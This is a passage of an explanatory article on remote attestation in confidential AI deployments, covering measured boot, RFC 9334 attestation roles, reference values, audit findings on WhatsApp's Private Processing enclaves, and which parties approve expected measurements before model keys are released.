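# Reference measurements and key release in attested AI deployments: who approves the expected values and how secrets reach enclaves

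## How an enclave proves what it is running

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what software it has loaded. The proof is a report signed with a key rooted in the processor, and the distant party reads it before trusting the computer with a secret. In AI, the secret is usually either a model's weights (the numbers it has learned, up to a few trillion) or the private text that somebody sends to the model.

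A company might train a model that a bank wants to run on its own servers, because the bank's data may not leave the building. The company will sell the use of the model but not a copy of its weights. It can encrypt the weights for delivery, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) rates them as too immature for AI at this scale. The plain weights therefore end up in the memory of a machine that the bank owns, and on an ordinary machine the bank's administrator can read all of the memory.

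The chip maker NVIDIA has published a reference design for this situation. The model arrives encrypted, and the key is sent only after a protected environment on the customer's machine has proved what it is. Vendors have begun to sell such arrangements. In May 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Google's Gemini 3.0 on Dell servers at customers' sites, with NVIDIA hardware protecting the weights, and said that SpaceXAI's models would follow.

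### Three parties and an enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to inference, the running of a trained model on new input. The model owner built or adapted the model. The data owner has the prompts and wants the answers. The service provider supplies the machines and is often a cloud company. The bank in the example is both data owner and service provider, while in a hosted chat service the three parties may be separate firms.

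NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes what the model owner, data owner and service provider each fear from the others. The model owner worries that whoever administers the machines will copy the weights. The data owner worries that the service provider might look at the data during processing, and that the model owner might misuse or leak it. The service provider is running someone else's program, which could be malicious and try to break out into the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the provider also has a commercial interest in being able to assure its customers that it cannot see their weights or data.

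An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the operator of the host machine should not be able to read. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. According to *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), recent NVIDIA GPUs have their own protected mode, and the main processor and the GPU agree on a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

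A remote model owner needs a way to tell a real enclave from an ordinary program that imitates one. The enclave therefore has to produce evidence, a signed report of its measurements, firmware versions and settings.

### From a hash to a signed report

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length computed from a file or a region of memory. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given hash. A few dozen bytes can therefore identify gigabytes of software.

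Measured boot applies this to a machine as it starts. Each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and stores the hash where later software cannot rewrite it. The usual store is a special register with a peculiar rule for writing, which TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* gives as an equation:

new value = HASH( old value || HASH(data) )

The two bars mean "joined end to end". Software can change such a register only by folding one more hash into its current value. It therefore can't set the register to a value of its choice, and the final value depends on every item and on their order.

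Here is how that goes on an Intel TDX machine, following the registers that the AI company Cohere lists for its own hosted service in Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*:

1. The hardware builds the virtual machine and measures the firmware that will start it. The result goes into a register called MRTD.
2. The configuration of that firmware goes into a second register, RTMR0.
3. The kernel (the core of the operating system), its start-up files and its boot parameters go into RTMR1 and RTMR2.
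4. The inference program and its settings go into RTMR3.

Suppose the bank's administrator swaps in a kernel that writes memory to disk. The preceding stage hashes this kernel and records the hash in the register before the kernel runs, and the kernel cannot remove it.

Nothing runs before the first component in such a chain, so no earlier component can measure it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, call components of this kind roots of trust, and a verifier accepts them because the manufacturer vouches for them. A chain may also have more than one signer. When Cohere's service runs on AMD machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the hardware report covers only the firmware that runs a virtual security chip. That chip records the rest of the boot and signs its own registers, and a field in the hardware report ties the report to the chip.

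On TDX, the virtual machine next asks the hardware for a report and passes it to the Quoting Enclave, a small Intel program that runs in its own enclave on the same host. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* explains that the Quoting Enclave confirms the report comes from that host, then signs it with a key whose chain of certification leads back to Intel.

A chain of certificates connects the report's signature to the chip's manufacturer. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. In the chain set out in AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), AMD's root key signs the certificate of an intermediate key, which signs the certificate of a key that exists in one chip only, and that key signs the report. Anyone who already holds AMD's root certificate can check each signature in turn and conclude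 that a genuine AMD chip made the report. The chip's key also depends on the patch level, that is, the security version numbers of its firmware and microcode. After an update, the chip signs with a different key whose certificate lists the new numbers, so a chip on old firmware cannot sign as a patched one.

The GPU needs its own evidence. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each Blackwell GPU at manufacture, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. According to Schambach and colleagues, each GPU of the earlier Hopper generation creates a new signing key at each boot and certifies it with its permanent key, and the verifier also asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.

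A dishonest host could still record a good report on Monday and present it on Friday, after changing the software. To prevent this, whoever wants the proof first sends a nonce, a random number used once, which the signed report must contain. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces verification to three checks: the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate chain, the measurement matches a reference that the checking party trusts, and the nonce is fresh. The first and third checks rely on mathematics and the chip maker, but the second requires someone to draw up a list of reference measurements.

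### The roles in RFC 9334

Vendors have many names for the participants in this exchange. The common vocabulary comes from RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al., cited above). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as an informational document, so it describes an architecture but is not binding. It defines seven roles, and the right-hand column below shows who or what would fill each one in the opening case under NVIDIA's design.

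| Role | Task | Holder when weights run on a customer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The enclave, including its GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence | Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | NVIDIA for its GPUs; for the rest, the supplier of the enclave software and the operator of the servers |
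| Verifier | Compares evidence with expected values and issues a result | An attestation service |
| Verifier owner | Sets the verifier's rules | The model owner, or an authority it hires |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key service, which releases or withholds the model key |
| Relying party owner | Sets the relying party's rules | The model owner |

Real software separates the verifier from the relying party. In Trustee, an open-source package for attestation and key release, the component that hands out keys leaves checking the evidence to a separate attestation service. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* identifies the first as the relying party and the second as the verifier.

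A single organisation can hold several of these roles, and Birkholz and colleagues allow any combination. NVIDIA's *Primary Roles* has the model provider run the verifier, the store of reference values and the key-release service, or contract an outside authority to do so. This seems reasonable for weights, because the model owner is protecting its own property. NVIDIA itself endorses the GPU, publishes the GPU's expected measurements, and operates a service that checks the GPU's evidence against them. Anyone who accepts a GPU's evidence through that service is therefore trusting NVIDIA for all three.

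Suppose the secret belonged to a user instead. If the model owner ran the enclave and the verifier, and also chose the expected values, the user would still be relying on the owner's promise, even though it came with signatures.

### Who carries the verdict

The evidence has to reach the verifier, and the verdict has to reach the relying party. Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes.

In the passport model, the enclave sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to whoever asks, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. Cohere uses this model on Intel hardware for Model Vault Encrypted, its service for running models inside enclaves. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the enclave gets a signed token from Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel operates. A proxy program on the customer's side checks Intel's signature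 and the approved policy, and only then sends a prompt.

In the background-check model, the enclave gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to a verifier. An employer does something similar when it asks a former employer about an applicant. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a release of model weights that works this way. Software in the enclave requests the model key and produces evidence containing a fresh nonce. The key service has an attestation service check the evidence, and releases the key if the evidence passes.

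The passport is convenient where many clients use the same enclave, since one verdict serves them all and each client needs to recognise only the verifier's signature. However, the verdict may be slightly out of date. Cohere's customers on Intel hardware don't send their own nonce. Intel supplies one when it issues the token, which then stays valid for a few minutes, so the customer relies on a verdict that is at most a few minutes old. A background check can be fresher, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee the verdict is still current, because the machine's state may change just after it signs.

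One program can also do both jobs. On AMD hardware, Cohere has the customer's proxy send the nonce and check the processor's evidence itself, relying on NVIDIA only for the GPU. Cohere calls this a background check too, and the RFC lists it as a variant, although the proxy sends nothing about the processor to an outside verifier.

### Weights released, prompts sent

The examples above protect different secrets, and it is easy to blur them because the enclave may be the very same one.

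For model weights, the relying party is a key service acting for the model owner. The encrypted weights can stay on the customer's disk for months, and the service decides whether to release the small key that decrypts them. It typically decides once, when the enclave starts. For prompts, the relying party is a program on the user's machine. The enclave generates a key pair and includes the public key in its evidence, and the program encrypts each prompt so that only that enclave can read it. Cohere's proxy repeats the attestation check for every session.

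Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting model weights and protecting user prompts as independent goals, and a system may meet one without the other. For example, a cloud service could decrypt the weights only inside an enclave but end the user's encrypted connection at a provider server outside it, which then forwards the text. The model owner's weights would be protected from the provider, but the provider could read every prompt. Users therefore can't determine who sees their prompts just from knowing that a service "runs in an enclave".

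Theft of the weights also does more damage than a leaked prompt, because the thief gets a working copy of the whole model that the owner cannot take back, while the prompt exposes one person's text. But users are usually much less able to check the enclave than model owners, who can employ engineers to write rules and read attestation reports. Most users will run whatever checking program the service gives them.

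### What the report leaves undecided

For either secret, attestation establishes that a genuine chip at a particular patch level loaded software with particular hashes. Measured boot "simply records" what was present and does not authenticate code, according to *Measured Boot Design*, part of the documentation for Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source firmware for Arm processors. An enclave with its debugging interface switched on still gets a validly signed report, which lists debugging as on. A program that decrypts the weights and posts them to a public website also has a hash, and the chip will sign a report containing it.

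Intel lets any party verify a quote and leaves that party to decide which checks to make. Cohere likewise warns its customers that the attested code sees their plain text and must still be trustworthy. So the company that sends its model to the bank needs a list of acceptable hashes before the first report arrives, and someone must know what software each hash represents when it is added to the list.

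## What a reference value states and what it leaves out

Reference values are the expected values with which a verifier compares the claims in an enclave's evidence. Birkholz and colleagues define a claim as a single piece of asserted information, usually a name and a value, such as "SNP firmware version: 23". Many vendors call reference values "golden measurements" or "known-good values". Birkholz and colleagues use the wider term because those names suggest that the verifier only tests whether two values are equal. A reference value can also be a minimum or one end of a range.

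### Evidence, endorsement and policy

Endorsements and reference values are easy to confuse because both often come from the manufacturer. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) distinguishes them more sharply than RFC 9334 does. The October 2026 draft would update the RFC and takes precedence where the two differ.

A verifier's inputs can be sorted into actual state, reference state and appraisal policy. Actual state describes one machine at one moment, so each claim has exactly one value. Reference state describes which values are acceptable or unacceptable, so a claim may have a set of values. The policy contains the rules for comparing the two states.

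In this scheme, endorsements and evidence both describe actual state, but different parties vouch for them. The manufacturer's endorsement typically covers the root of trust, and the machine's own evidence covers the later boot stages.

Suppose the bank's server has an AMD processor, and the model owner cares about the version of its SNP firmware, which manages AMD's enclaves. The number 23 might then turn up four times:

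- **Evidence:** the chip's signed report gives the SNP firmware version as 23.
- **Endorsement:** AMD's certificate ties the key that signed the report to a genuine chip at version 23.
- **Reference value:** the model owner's list contains the number 23.
- **Policy:** the reported version must be at least 23.

Whether a machine is accepted depends on both the reference value on the owner's list and how the policy uses it. If the reference value is 23 and the policy requires an exact match, a machine with version 24 would be rejected. A vendor may suggest how to make the comparison, but Thaler and colleagues let the verifier owner decide.

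Endorsements can also be conditional. For example, a device might hold a security certification only if its serial number falls in a certain range and its firmware has a certain configuration. When the condition holds, the verifier adds the endorsed claim to the actual state, and it repeats this until no more endorsements apply. The endorser sets the matching rule because the rule only determines whether the endorser's own statement applies to the device, but the verifier owner still decides whether a certified device is good enough.

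### Four ways to compare

Birkholz and colleagues list four kinds of check: whether a claim equals a reference value, falls within a range, belongs to a set, or agrees with another claim.

A verifier can only check whether a hash equals a reference value or belongs to a set of them. It can't tell from two hashes which kernel is newer, so every release needs a new entry. A set with two entries lets an owner run the old and new releases side by side during an upgrade. Thaler and colleagues also allow sets of forbidden values. These can block a particular release, but they are a poor main defence for hashes because changing one byte of a banned program produces a hash that isn't on the list.

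Version numbers have an order, so an owner can set a minimum. This saves work at every update, but the owner is also approving versions that the vendor has not written yet, on the assumption that they will be no worse.

The fourth check needs no expected value from outside, because it compares two claims with each other. For example, Meta runs WhatsApp's AI features in enclaves on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, in a system called Private Processing, which the security firm Trail of Bits audited before launch. According to the firm's *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the WhatsApp app read the processor's patch level from the signed report but did not compare it with the patch level in AMD's certificate. Compromised firmware can put any number into the report, but it can't change the certificate or sign as a patched chip. Meta has since made the app check that the two patch levels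 agree.

In *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of check to a server with two sources of evidence, the processor and the GPU. They wrote the draft for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, with two companies. The draft requires the enclave to compute the GPU's nonce from the same inputs as the processor's nonce, so that the verifier can recompute the GPU's nonce and confirm that both reports belong to the same session.

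### The layers of an AI server

An AI server needs a reference value for each layer that could expose the secret. The table gives the usual arrangement on AMD hardware.

| Layer | What the owner lists | Usual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware and microcode | A minimum version for each component | Range |
| Guest firmware, which starts the virtual machine | A hash | Set membership |
| Kernel, its start-up files and command line | The same hash, which covers these too | Set membership |
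| Root filesystem | No separate entry if an earlier layer contains its hash | Equality, checked inside the enclave |
| Container and its policy | A hash of the image, or of the document that says what may run | Set membership |
| GPU firmware and driver | NVIDIA's expected measurements for the permitted versions | Equality, often with a minimum version |
| Security settings | Debugging off, the GPU's protected mode on, and so on | Equality |

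The root filesystem holds most of the software in the virtual machine, but it usually has no entry of its own on the list. In Contrast, Edgeless Systems' software for running groups of containers, called pods, in their own small enclaves, the measurement covers the root filesystem indirectly. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* explains that the measurement covers the guest firmware, the start-up files, the kernel and the kernel's command line, which contains a dm-verity hash of the root filesystem. Dm-verity is a Linux feature that checks each block read from disk against a tree of hashes, and the command line holds the top hash of that tree. If someone changes a file, the check fails when the kernel reads it. Changing the hash to match the new file would change the command line and therefore the measurement.

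Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes a similar chain, except that the start-up files contain the filesystem's hash. Meta keeps the application container separate from the base system so that engineers can update either without rebuilding the other. A loader in the base system checks each package against a manifest of expected hashes before starting it. When using Contrast, the owner lists one hash for each pod. This hash identifies the start-up document containing the pod's policy. The firmware and kernel values stay the same whatever the pod runs.

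The GPU adds a second vendor, NVIDIA, which generates the expected measurements when it builds a driver or a version of the VBIOS (the GPU's own firmware), according to its *RIM Introduction*. Meta's enclave receives these values from the host at boot, compares the GPU's signed report with them, and shuts down if anything differs. Its checking code also contains a fixed list of the VBIOS versions that Meta uses, which presumably stops a host from presenting genuine values for an old version. On a server with eight GPUs, Spina and colleagues require a report from each GPU and reject the whole machine if any of them fails.

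An owner may never handle the GPU's hashes, which keeps the policy short. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a policy can test after NVIDIA's software has checked the evidence, including the driver version, the VBIOS version, and a single result for whether the measurements matched.

Genuine hardware can also fail a comparison with its reference values. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working normally. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warned that drivers before version 550.127.05 did not allow for this change, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation although nobody had tampered with it. The operator then has to find out whether the machine or the reference value is wrong, and will probably be tempted to loosen the check.

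### How vendors publish the values

Reference values are commonly packaged in a reference integrity manifest. The *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*, published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body for trusted hardware, requires a manifest to identify its issuer, the producer of the values, and the device or component they describe. The manifest must also contain the measurements and a means of checking that it is intact. The model does not prescribe a file format.

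According to the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, NVIDIA runs a public service from which anyone can fetch manifests as signed SWID tags or as CoRIM files. SWID is an older standard for labelling software. CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is the format that the IETF is developing for attestation. A CoRIM file is in a compact binary encoding, is usually signed, and holds one or more smaller records, each with the expected values for a device's hardware and firmware. The driver and the VBIOS have separate manifests, each named after an exact version, so a verifier needs the manifests that match both versions.

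The CoRIM format is still changing. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* specifies draft 06 for the company's network devices, while the IETF group had reached draft 11 by July 2026. A verifier written for the newest draft might therefore also have to support an older one.

The process is more manual for AMD's patch levels. Edgeless Systems tells its users to download AMD's latest firmware package for their processor family and look up the SNP firmware's security version in the release notes. To get the other components' versions, they have to ask whoever supplied the server or its firmware.

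### The acceptance rule

With the layers in place, the basic test fits on one line:

accept if and only if M ∈ A, and vᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every component i, and sⱼ = rⱼ for every required setting j

M is the measurement in the evidence, and A is the set of approved measurements. Each vᵢ is the version of one firmware component, and mᵢ is its minimum version. Each sⱼ is a reported setting, and rⱼ is its required value, such as "off" for debugging. All three parts must hold, so the check fails if any firmware is below its minimum version, even when the measurement is approved.

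The Contrast manifest has a field for each part. TrustedMeasurement holds an approved measurement, MinimumTCB holds the minimum versions, and GuestPolicy and PlatformInfo hold the settings. The documentation lists the versions on a sample machine: boot loader 9, TEE 0 (the operating system of AMD's security processor), SNP firmware 23 and microcode 72. Suppose a model owner adopts those four numbers as minimums, and a second machine then requests the key.

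| Component | Minimum | Sample machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| TEE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SNP firmware | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Microcode | 72 | 72 | 75 |
| Result | | Accepted | Rejected |

The second machine fails because its SNP firmware is at version 22, below the minimum of 23, and the rule compares each component only with its own minimum. Its newer microcode and higher total (106 against 104) make no difference. This is the right behaviour, because each number counts the security fixes in one piece of firmware, and newer microcode would not fix a hole that version 23 of the SNP firmware closed. Neither machine is newer overall, so a single version number for the whole processor would not be meaningful.

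It also matters which version number the verifier reads, because an AMD machine can run newer firmware provisionally, before the operator commits to it. Contrast ignores the provisional version, since the operator could roll it back at any time. It requires both the currently committed version and the version committed when the enclave started to meet the minimum.

Contrast also differs slightly from the one-line rule, because its manifest can list several complete sets of values. A machine must satisfy every condition in at least one set. This makes sense because AMD numbers the firmware of each processor family separately, so a minimum version for one family means little for another. The hash of the pod's start-up document must also be on the manifest's list of policies. Another field can restrict the rule to particular chips, and leaving its list empty allows every chip.

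On Intel's TDX, the manifest lists exact hashes instead of minimums. One of them is for the TDX module, the Intel software that creates the enclaves. An AMD server with newer firmware than required passes without the owner doing anything, but a server with a new TDX module fails until somebody adds the module's hash. AMD's arrangement is easier to maintain, while Intel's ensures that nobody runs a module the owner hasn't listed.

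A setting that the rule does not mention can have any value. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp checked whether debugging and migration to another host were off. It did not check several other protections, such as whether the processor hid the encrypted contents of memory from the host, or whether the machine could use add-on memory devices. Trail of Bits classed the finding as informational. Meta answered that its current kernel did not support the remaining settings and that it was working with vendors to add them.

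### Inputs that the measurement misses

A machine can satisfy the whole rule and still run code that nobody approved. Trail of Bits found two ways this could have happened to WhatsApp's enclaves and rated both as high severity. Meta fixed both before launch.

Finding TOB-WAPI-13 concerned environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program reads when it starts. Some of them affect which code the program loads. The host supplied each enclave with a disk image of configuration files and certificates, and one of the files set environment variables for a service in the enclave. The measurement did not cover this image, and the enclave did not validate it. Anyone who controlled the host could therefore have run unapproved code inside the enclave without causing attestation to fail. Meta fixed this by allowing only variables on a set list and limiting each value to 50 characters,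 which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes.

TOB-WAPI-17 concerned ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the host's software supplies these tables, which can contain small programs that the operating system runs while looking for devices. The tables were not part of the enclave's initial memory, so AMD's launch measurement did not include them. A malicious host could have used them to read or change memory that the enclave was supposed to protect. Meta replaced the boot loader with one that contains the expected hash of the tables and checks the host's tables against it. The launch measurement covers the expected hash, so a host can't change the hash to match altered tables without also changing the measurement.

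Trail of Bits had recommended a different fix, a virtual security chip that would record the tables as part of measured boot. The verifier would then check the table's hash, whereas in Meta's design the enclave rejects the wrong table. Recording is more flexible if legitimate tables vary, but Meta's approach gives the phone one fewer value to check.

Both findings have the same cause. A hash identifies a program, but the program's behavior also depends on its input. If P is the measured program and x is an input from the host, approving the hash of P means approving P(x) for every x that P will accept. The repair for the ACPI tables allowed only one value of x. The repair for the environment variables allowed many values but excluded the dangerous ones, provided that Meta's list of permitted variables is right.

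Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* draws a rule from this for other developers: an enclave must either measure each piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. The article also predicts that other systems will repeat these mistakes. That seems likely, because most of the software inside an enclave was written for ordinary servers, which trust their own configuration files and hardware tables.

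### What to measure and what to validate

Some inputs have to differ from one machine to the next, which makes it impractical to measure everything. The disk image in WhatsApp's system, for example, included the host's network address and the certificate of its particular chip. If the measurement covered them, every server would have its own hash and somebody would have to approve each one. NVIDIA has the same difficulty, and its *TPM Reference Measurements* explains that the company publishes values only for boot registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. The owner has to find values for the other registers or leave them out of the rule.

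A hash fixed at boot also can't cover inputs that change often, such as the list of withdrawn software that Meta updates every three hours. The enclave and the phone instead accept the list if it carries a recent signature from the right key. This lets the content change freely, but whoever holds the key decides what is approved.

System prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model, fall in between. Changing one can alter what the model does with a user's data without changing any program. They are small and change only when the operator decides, so hashing them takes little work. Spina and colleagues recommend hashing system prompts, filter rules and safety policies, and keeping them in separate files so that each has its own measurement. Meta records the hashes of its system prompts in an outside log, and its enclaves include proof of this in their evidence.

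Model weights are much larger. A file can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues consider hashing it at boot too slow. They rely on authenticated encryption, which adds a short tag to the encrypted file so that decryption fails if anyone without the key has altered it. The enclave has to read every byte to decrypt the weights anyway, so the check adds little work. For the model owner, this is about as good as a hash. A user who doubts the owner learns only that somebody with the key encrypted these weights, not which model is running. Spina and colleagues therefore also want a digest of the weights in the evidence.

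Their approach treats weights as data, which is correct only if the file format can't carry code. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclaves loaded weights from Python's pickle format, which can execute arbitrary code when the file is opened. A weights file in that format is a program, which reviewers would have great trouble reading. Meta has since moved to different inference software that loads weights from safetensors, a format that holds only data.

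A hash that covers every byte of a set of files can still leave out their names. Meta computed the digest of such a set by hashing each file's contents and then hashing the results together in order of file name, but it did not include the names themselves. Two folders with the same contents under different file names could therefore have the same digest, although the enclave would use the files differently. Trail of Bits rated this as low severity and recommended hashing a package that preserves the names. Meta left the issue unresolved, saying that these files cannot introduce unmeasured code.

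Users' prompts and the documents a model looks up while answering can't have reference values, because nobody knows them beforehand. For documents, Spina and colleagues propose a signed list of permitted sources, with software in the enclave that monitors for connections to any others. A document from a permitted source can still be false or malicious. Spina and colleagues also warn that Python programs may load or generate code while running, which measurements of files can miss. An owner who approves such an enclave is approving both the interpreter and any code it later loads or generates.

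## Who supplies the expected values and who approves them

The company that sends its model to the bank now has to fill in its list of acceptable values. This work, often called "supplying reference values", consists of three jobs that different people can do: producing a value, vouching for it, and approving it for a given secret.

### Producing, vouching and approving

Producing an expected value means working out which hash or version number will appear in an enclave's evidence for a piece of software. Anyone with the software and the right tools can do this. Vouching for the value means signing a statement about it, such as "this is the hash of our newest driver". Approving it means deciding that a machine with this value may receive a particular secret.

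If someone finds a security hole in an NVIDIA driver, a model owner should stop approving that driver, even though NVIDIA's signed statement about its hash is still true. The statement confirms only that NVIDIA built the driver and that the hash matches. NVIDIA couldn't have promised that the driver was fit to guard anybody's weights, since it doesn't know whose weights they are or what a thief would pay for them.

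Approval also depends on the secret. An enclave image that copies every prompt into a log for the model owner may be safe for the owner's weights but unacceptable for the bank's prompts. Calimero Network's *Policy Management* describes one way to separate approvals for different purposes. Calimero's key service, which itself runs in Intel TDX enclaves, has separate lists of approved measurements for its debugging and locked-down versions. Every image on those lists is genuine. The key service reads which list applies from a file inside its own image and won't start if its settings name a different one, so an operator can't accidentally set up a debugging service to give keys to production machines.

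### What each party knows and could gain

Seven parties might have a say in which expected values go on the list. They know different things about the machine, and most could gain from a bad entry.

| Party | What it can know | What it might gain from a bad approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which firmware it released and which versions have known flaws | Fewer complaints, if owners keep accepting old firmware |
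| GPU maker | The same for GPU firmware and drivers | The same |
| Cloud provider | What runs on the host, and any guest firmware it supplies | Access to weights or prompts, or less patching |
| Image builder | What went into the image, if its build machines are clean | A hidden route to the secrets, or a release that ships on time |
| Model owner | How the serving software handles weights and prompts | Users' prompts, for training or debugging |
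| Data owner | How sensitive its data is, but usually little about the software | A copy of the weights |
| Key-release authority | Which values are on the list and which machines received keys | The weights, or fewer refused machines to explain |

Convenience probably causes more bad approvals than the theft listed in the right-hand column. For example, an engineer whose new server fails attestation on a Friday evening can make it pass by adding one hash to the expected values.

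The parties who know the most about the software are also often not the ones with the most reason to be strict about it. The image builder knows the most about the image and has the best opportunity to hide something in it. The data owner has good reason to be strict about software that reads its prompts, but is usually the party least able to judge that software. It is sensible for the parties with knowledge to produce and vouch for the values, and for whoever would suffer the loss to approve them. This is straightforward for weights, since the model owner is well informed and would suffer the loss. It is harder for prompts, because the data owner usually lacks the knowledge to judge what it is approving.

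### How NVIDIA and Meta divide the powers

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture assigns most of these powers explicitly. In the version for whole virtual machines, described in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider controls the contents of the guest image and defines the approved measurements and release conditions. A key-release authority holds the reference values, sets the verifier's policy, configures the key service and audits releases. The platform operator runs the hosts and their firmware. NVIDIA trusts the operator to keep the service available, but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or the enclave's decrypted memory.

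This separates control of the list from control of the machines. A rogue administrator at the bank has a machine but can't add an image to the list, while a rogue employee of the key-release authority can add an image but, by default, has no administrative access to a host to run it on. Stealing the weights would take both of them, or one of them and a break-in.

The division between the model owner and the authority is less clear, because the owner "defines" the approved measurements while the authority "owns" the reference values. The verifier checks only against the list it has, so anyone who can edit that list can in effect approve an image, whatever the owner intended. An owner who contracts an outside authority would want some technical check on this, such as a verifier that accepts the list only if the owner has signed it. NVIDIA accepts the problem as a limit of the design, which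 does not protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, or against a malicious guest image from the model provider.

In the container version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider supplies the serving code and workload image, and the supplier of the confidential-computing software provides the guest image or its start-up files. The model owner therefore approves a base system that another firm built, and relies on that firm's statement of what the hash represents.

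Neither version gives the data owner approval over the image. The bank controls who may send data in, where the answers go and how long anyone keeps logs, but the model provider defines the program that reads the bank's prompts. NVIDIA says the parties need not read all of each other's code if they agree on signed software, measured builds, network paths and logging rules, but that code handling customers' data may still need source review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build. A bank that wants those things should ask for them in the contract, before the image goes on the list.

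NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires a process for registering measurements and calls for logs and audits to show the policy version and an identifier for the reference value. An investigator can use these records to find the list entry that allowed a bad image to receive a key. The investigator can find the person responsible only if the registration process also recorded who added the entry and why.

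For Meta's GPUs, two companies divide the three jobs. NVIDIA produces the expected measurements and vouches for them, and Meta narrows them to a fixed list of deployed versions in its enclaves' checking code. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), the list covers the GPUs' firmware and the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs.

The fixed list protects Meta against flawed new firmware as well as a host that offers old values. If NVIDIA published a new firmware version with a serious flaw, its signed measurements would be correct, but Meta's enclaves would reject that version until somebody at Meta added it to the list. However, Meta has to change its enclave software whenever it wants to use new GPU firmware. This seems a good trade-off for a company that controls its own data centres, but a model owner whose customers all buy different servers would have a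 much longer list to maintain.

### Compute, accept or capture

An approver can compute an expected value from source code, accept it from a vendor's signed list, or read it from a running machine. An owner can get the hash of Intel's TDX module in all three ways, so the module allows a fair comparison of them.

Edgeless Systems describes three ways for users of its Contrast software to get the module's hash. They can rebuild the module by following the build instructions linked in Intel's release notes, which takes the most work but confirms that the hash belongs to publicly readable source code. They can download the built module from Intel's public repository and hash it on a machine they trust, which means relying on Intel's build and on the download. Or they can log in to the server and run a command that prints the installed module's hash.

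Customers often have no practical choice but to accept the vendor's expected values. NVIDIA, for example, doesn't publish the full source of its GPU firmware, so customers can't rebuild it to check the values. A signed list at least proves that the values came from NVIDIA, but it doesn't prove that NVIDIA's build machines hadn't been compromised or that the listed version is free of flaws.

Reading the expected value from the server is the quickest method, but it needs care. Edgeless Systems warns that the server, or the connection to it, may already be compromised. Suppose an attacker has replaced the kernel on the bank's server with one that copies memory to disk, and its hash is h. The model owner logs in, reads h, and adds it to the approved set A. When the server next requests the key, its evidence contains h, which is in A, so the check passes. Any kernel installed when the owner read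 the value would pass in the same way, so the check can detect later changes but can't show that the kernel was sound to begin with.

Taking the value from signed evidence helps a little, because a compromised host can make an ordinary command print any hash but can't forge the processor's signature. However, the processor will also sign an accurate report about a malicious kernel, and the owner will then copy that kernel's hash into the list.

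The same problem arises with chip identities. Contrast can be set to accept only particular chips, which is useful when the owner knows that those machines are in a guarded room. Edgeless Systems says the owner must have physical access to each machine when reading its chip's identity, because a remote session might connect to a different computer that has a genuine processor but that an attacker can physically tamper with.

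Calimero Network's method of capturing expected values is more careful than logging in and copying them. An automated workflow starts the new version of the key service in a temporary TDX enclave, specifying the container by its exact digest. The workflow requests a signed report, extracts the measurements and proposes them as a change to the policy file. Another check confirms that the values are hexadecimal strings of the right length. Two members of Calimero's security team must then confirm that the proposed values match the signed report and approve the change.

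This procedure should catch typing errors and any changes somebody makes to the values between the test machine and the policy file, but it would not necessarily catch a malicious image. If an attacker had tampered with the container before the test, the report would contain the tampered container's measurements, and both reviewers could truthfully confirm that the proposed change matched the report. To detect the tampering, they would need an independent value to compare with the measurements, ideally one computed from the source on another machine.

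Capturing expected values from a machine is reasonable when the approver controls that machine and everything loaded on it. It may also be unavoidable for boot registers whose values differ between servers. In those cases the owner can measure the server in its own laboratory before shipping it, so that the value is at least recorded before the bank has access.

### Why one party's build cannot assure the others

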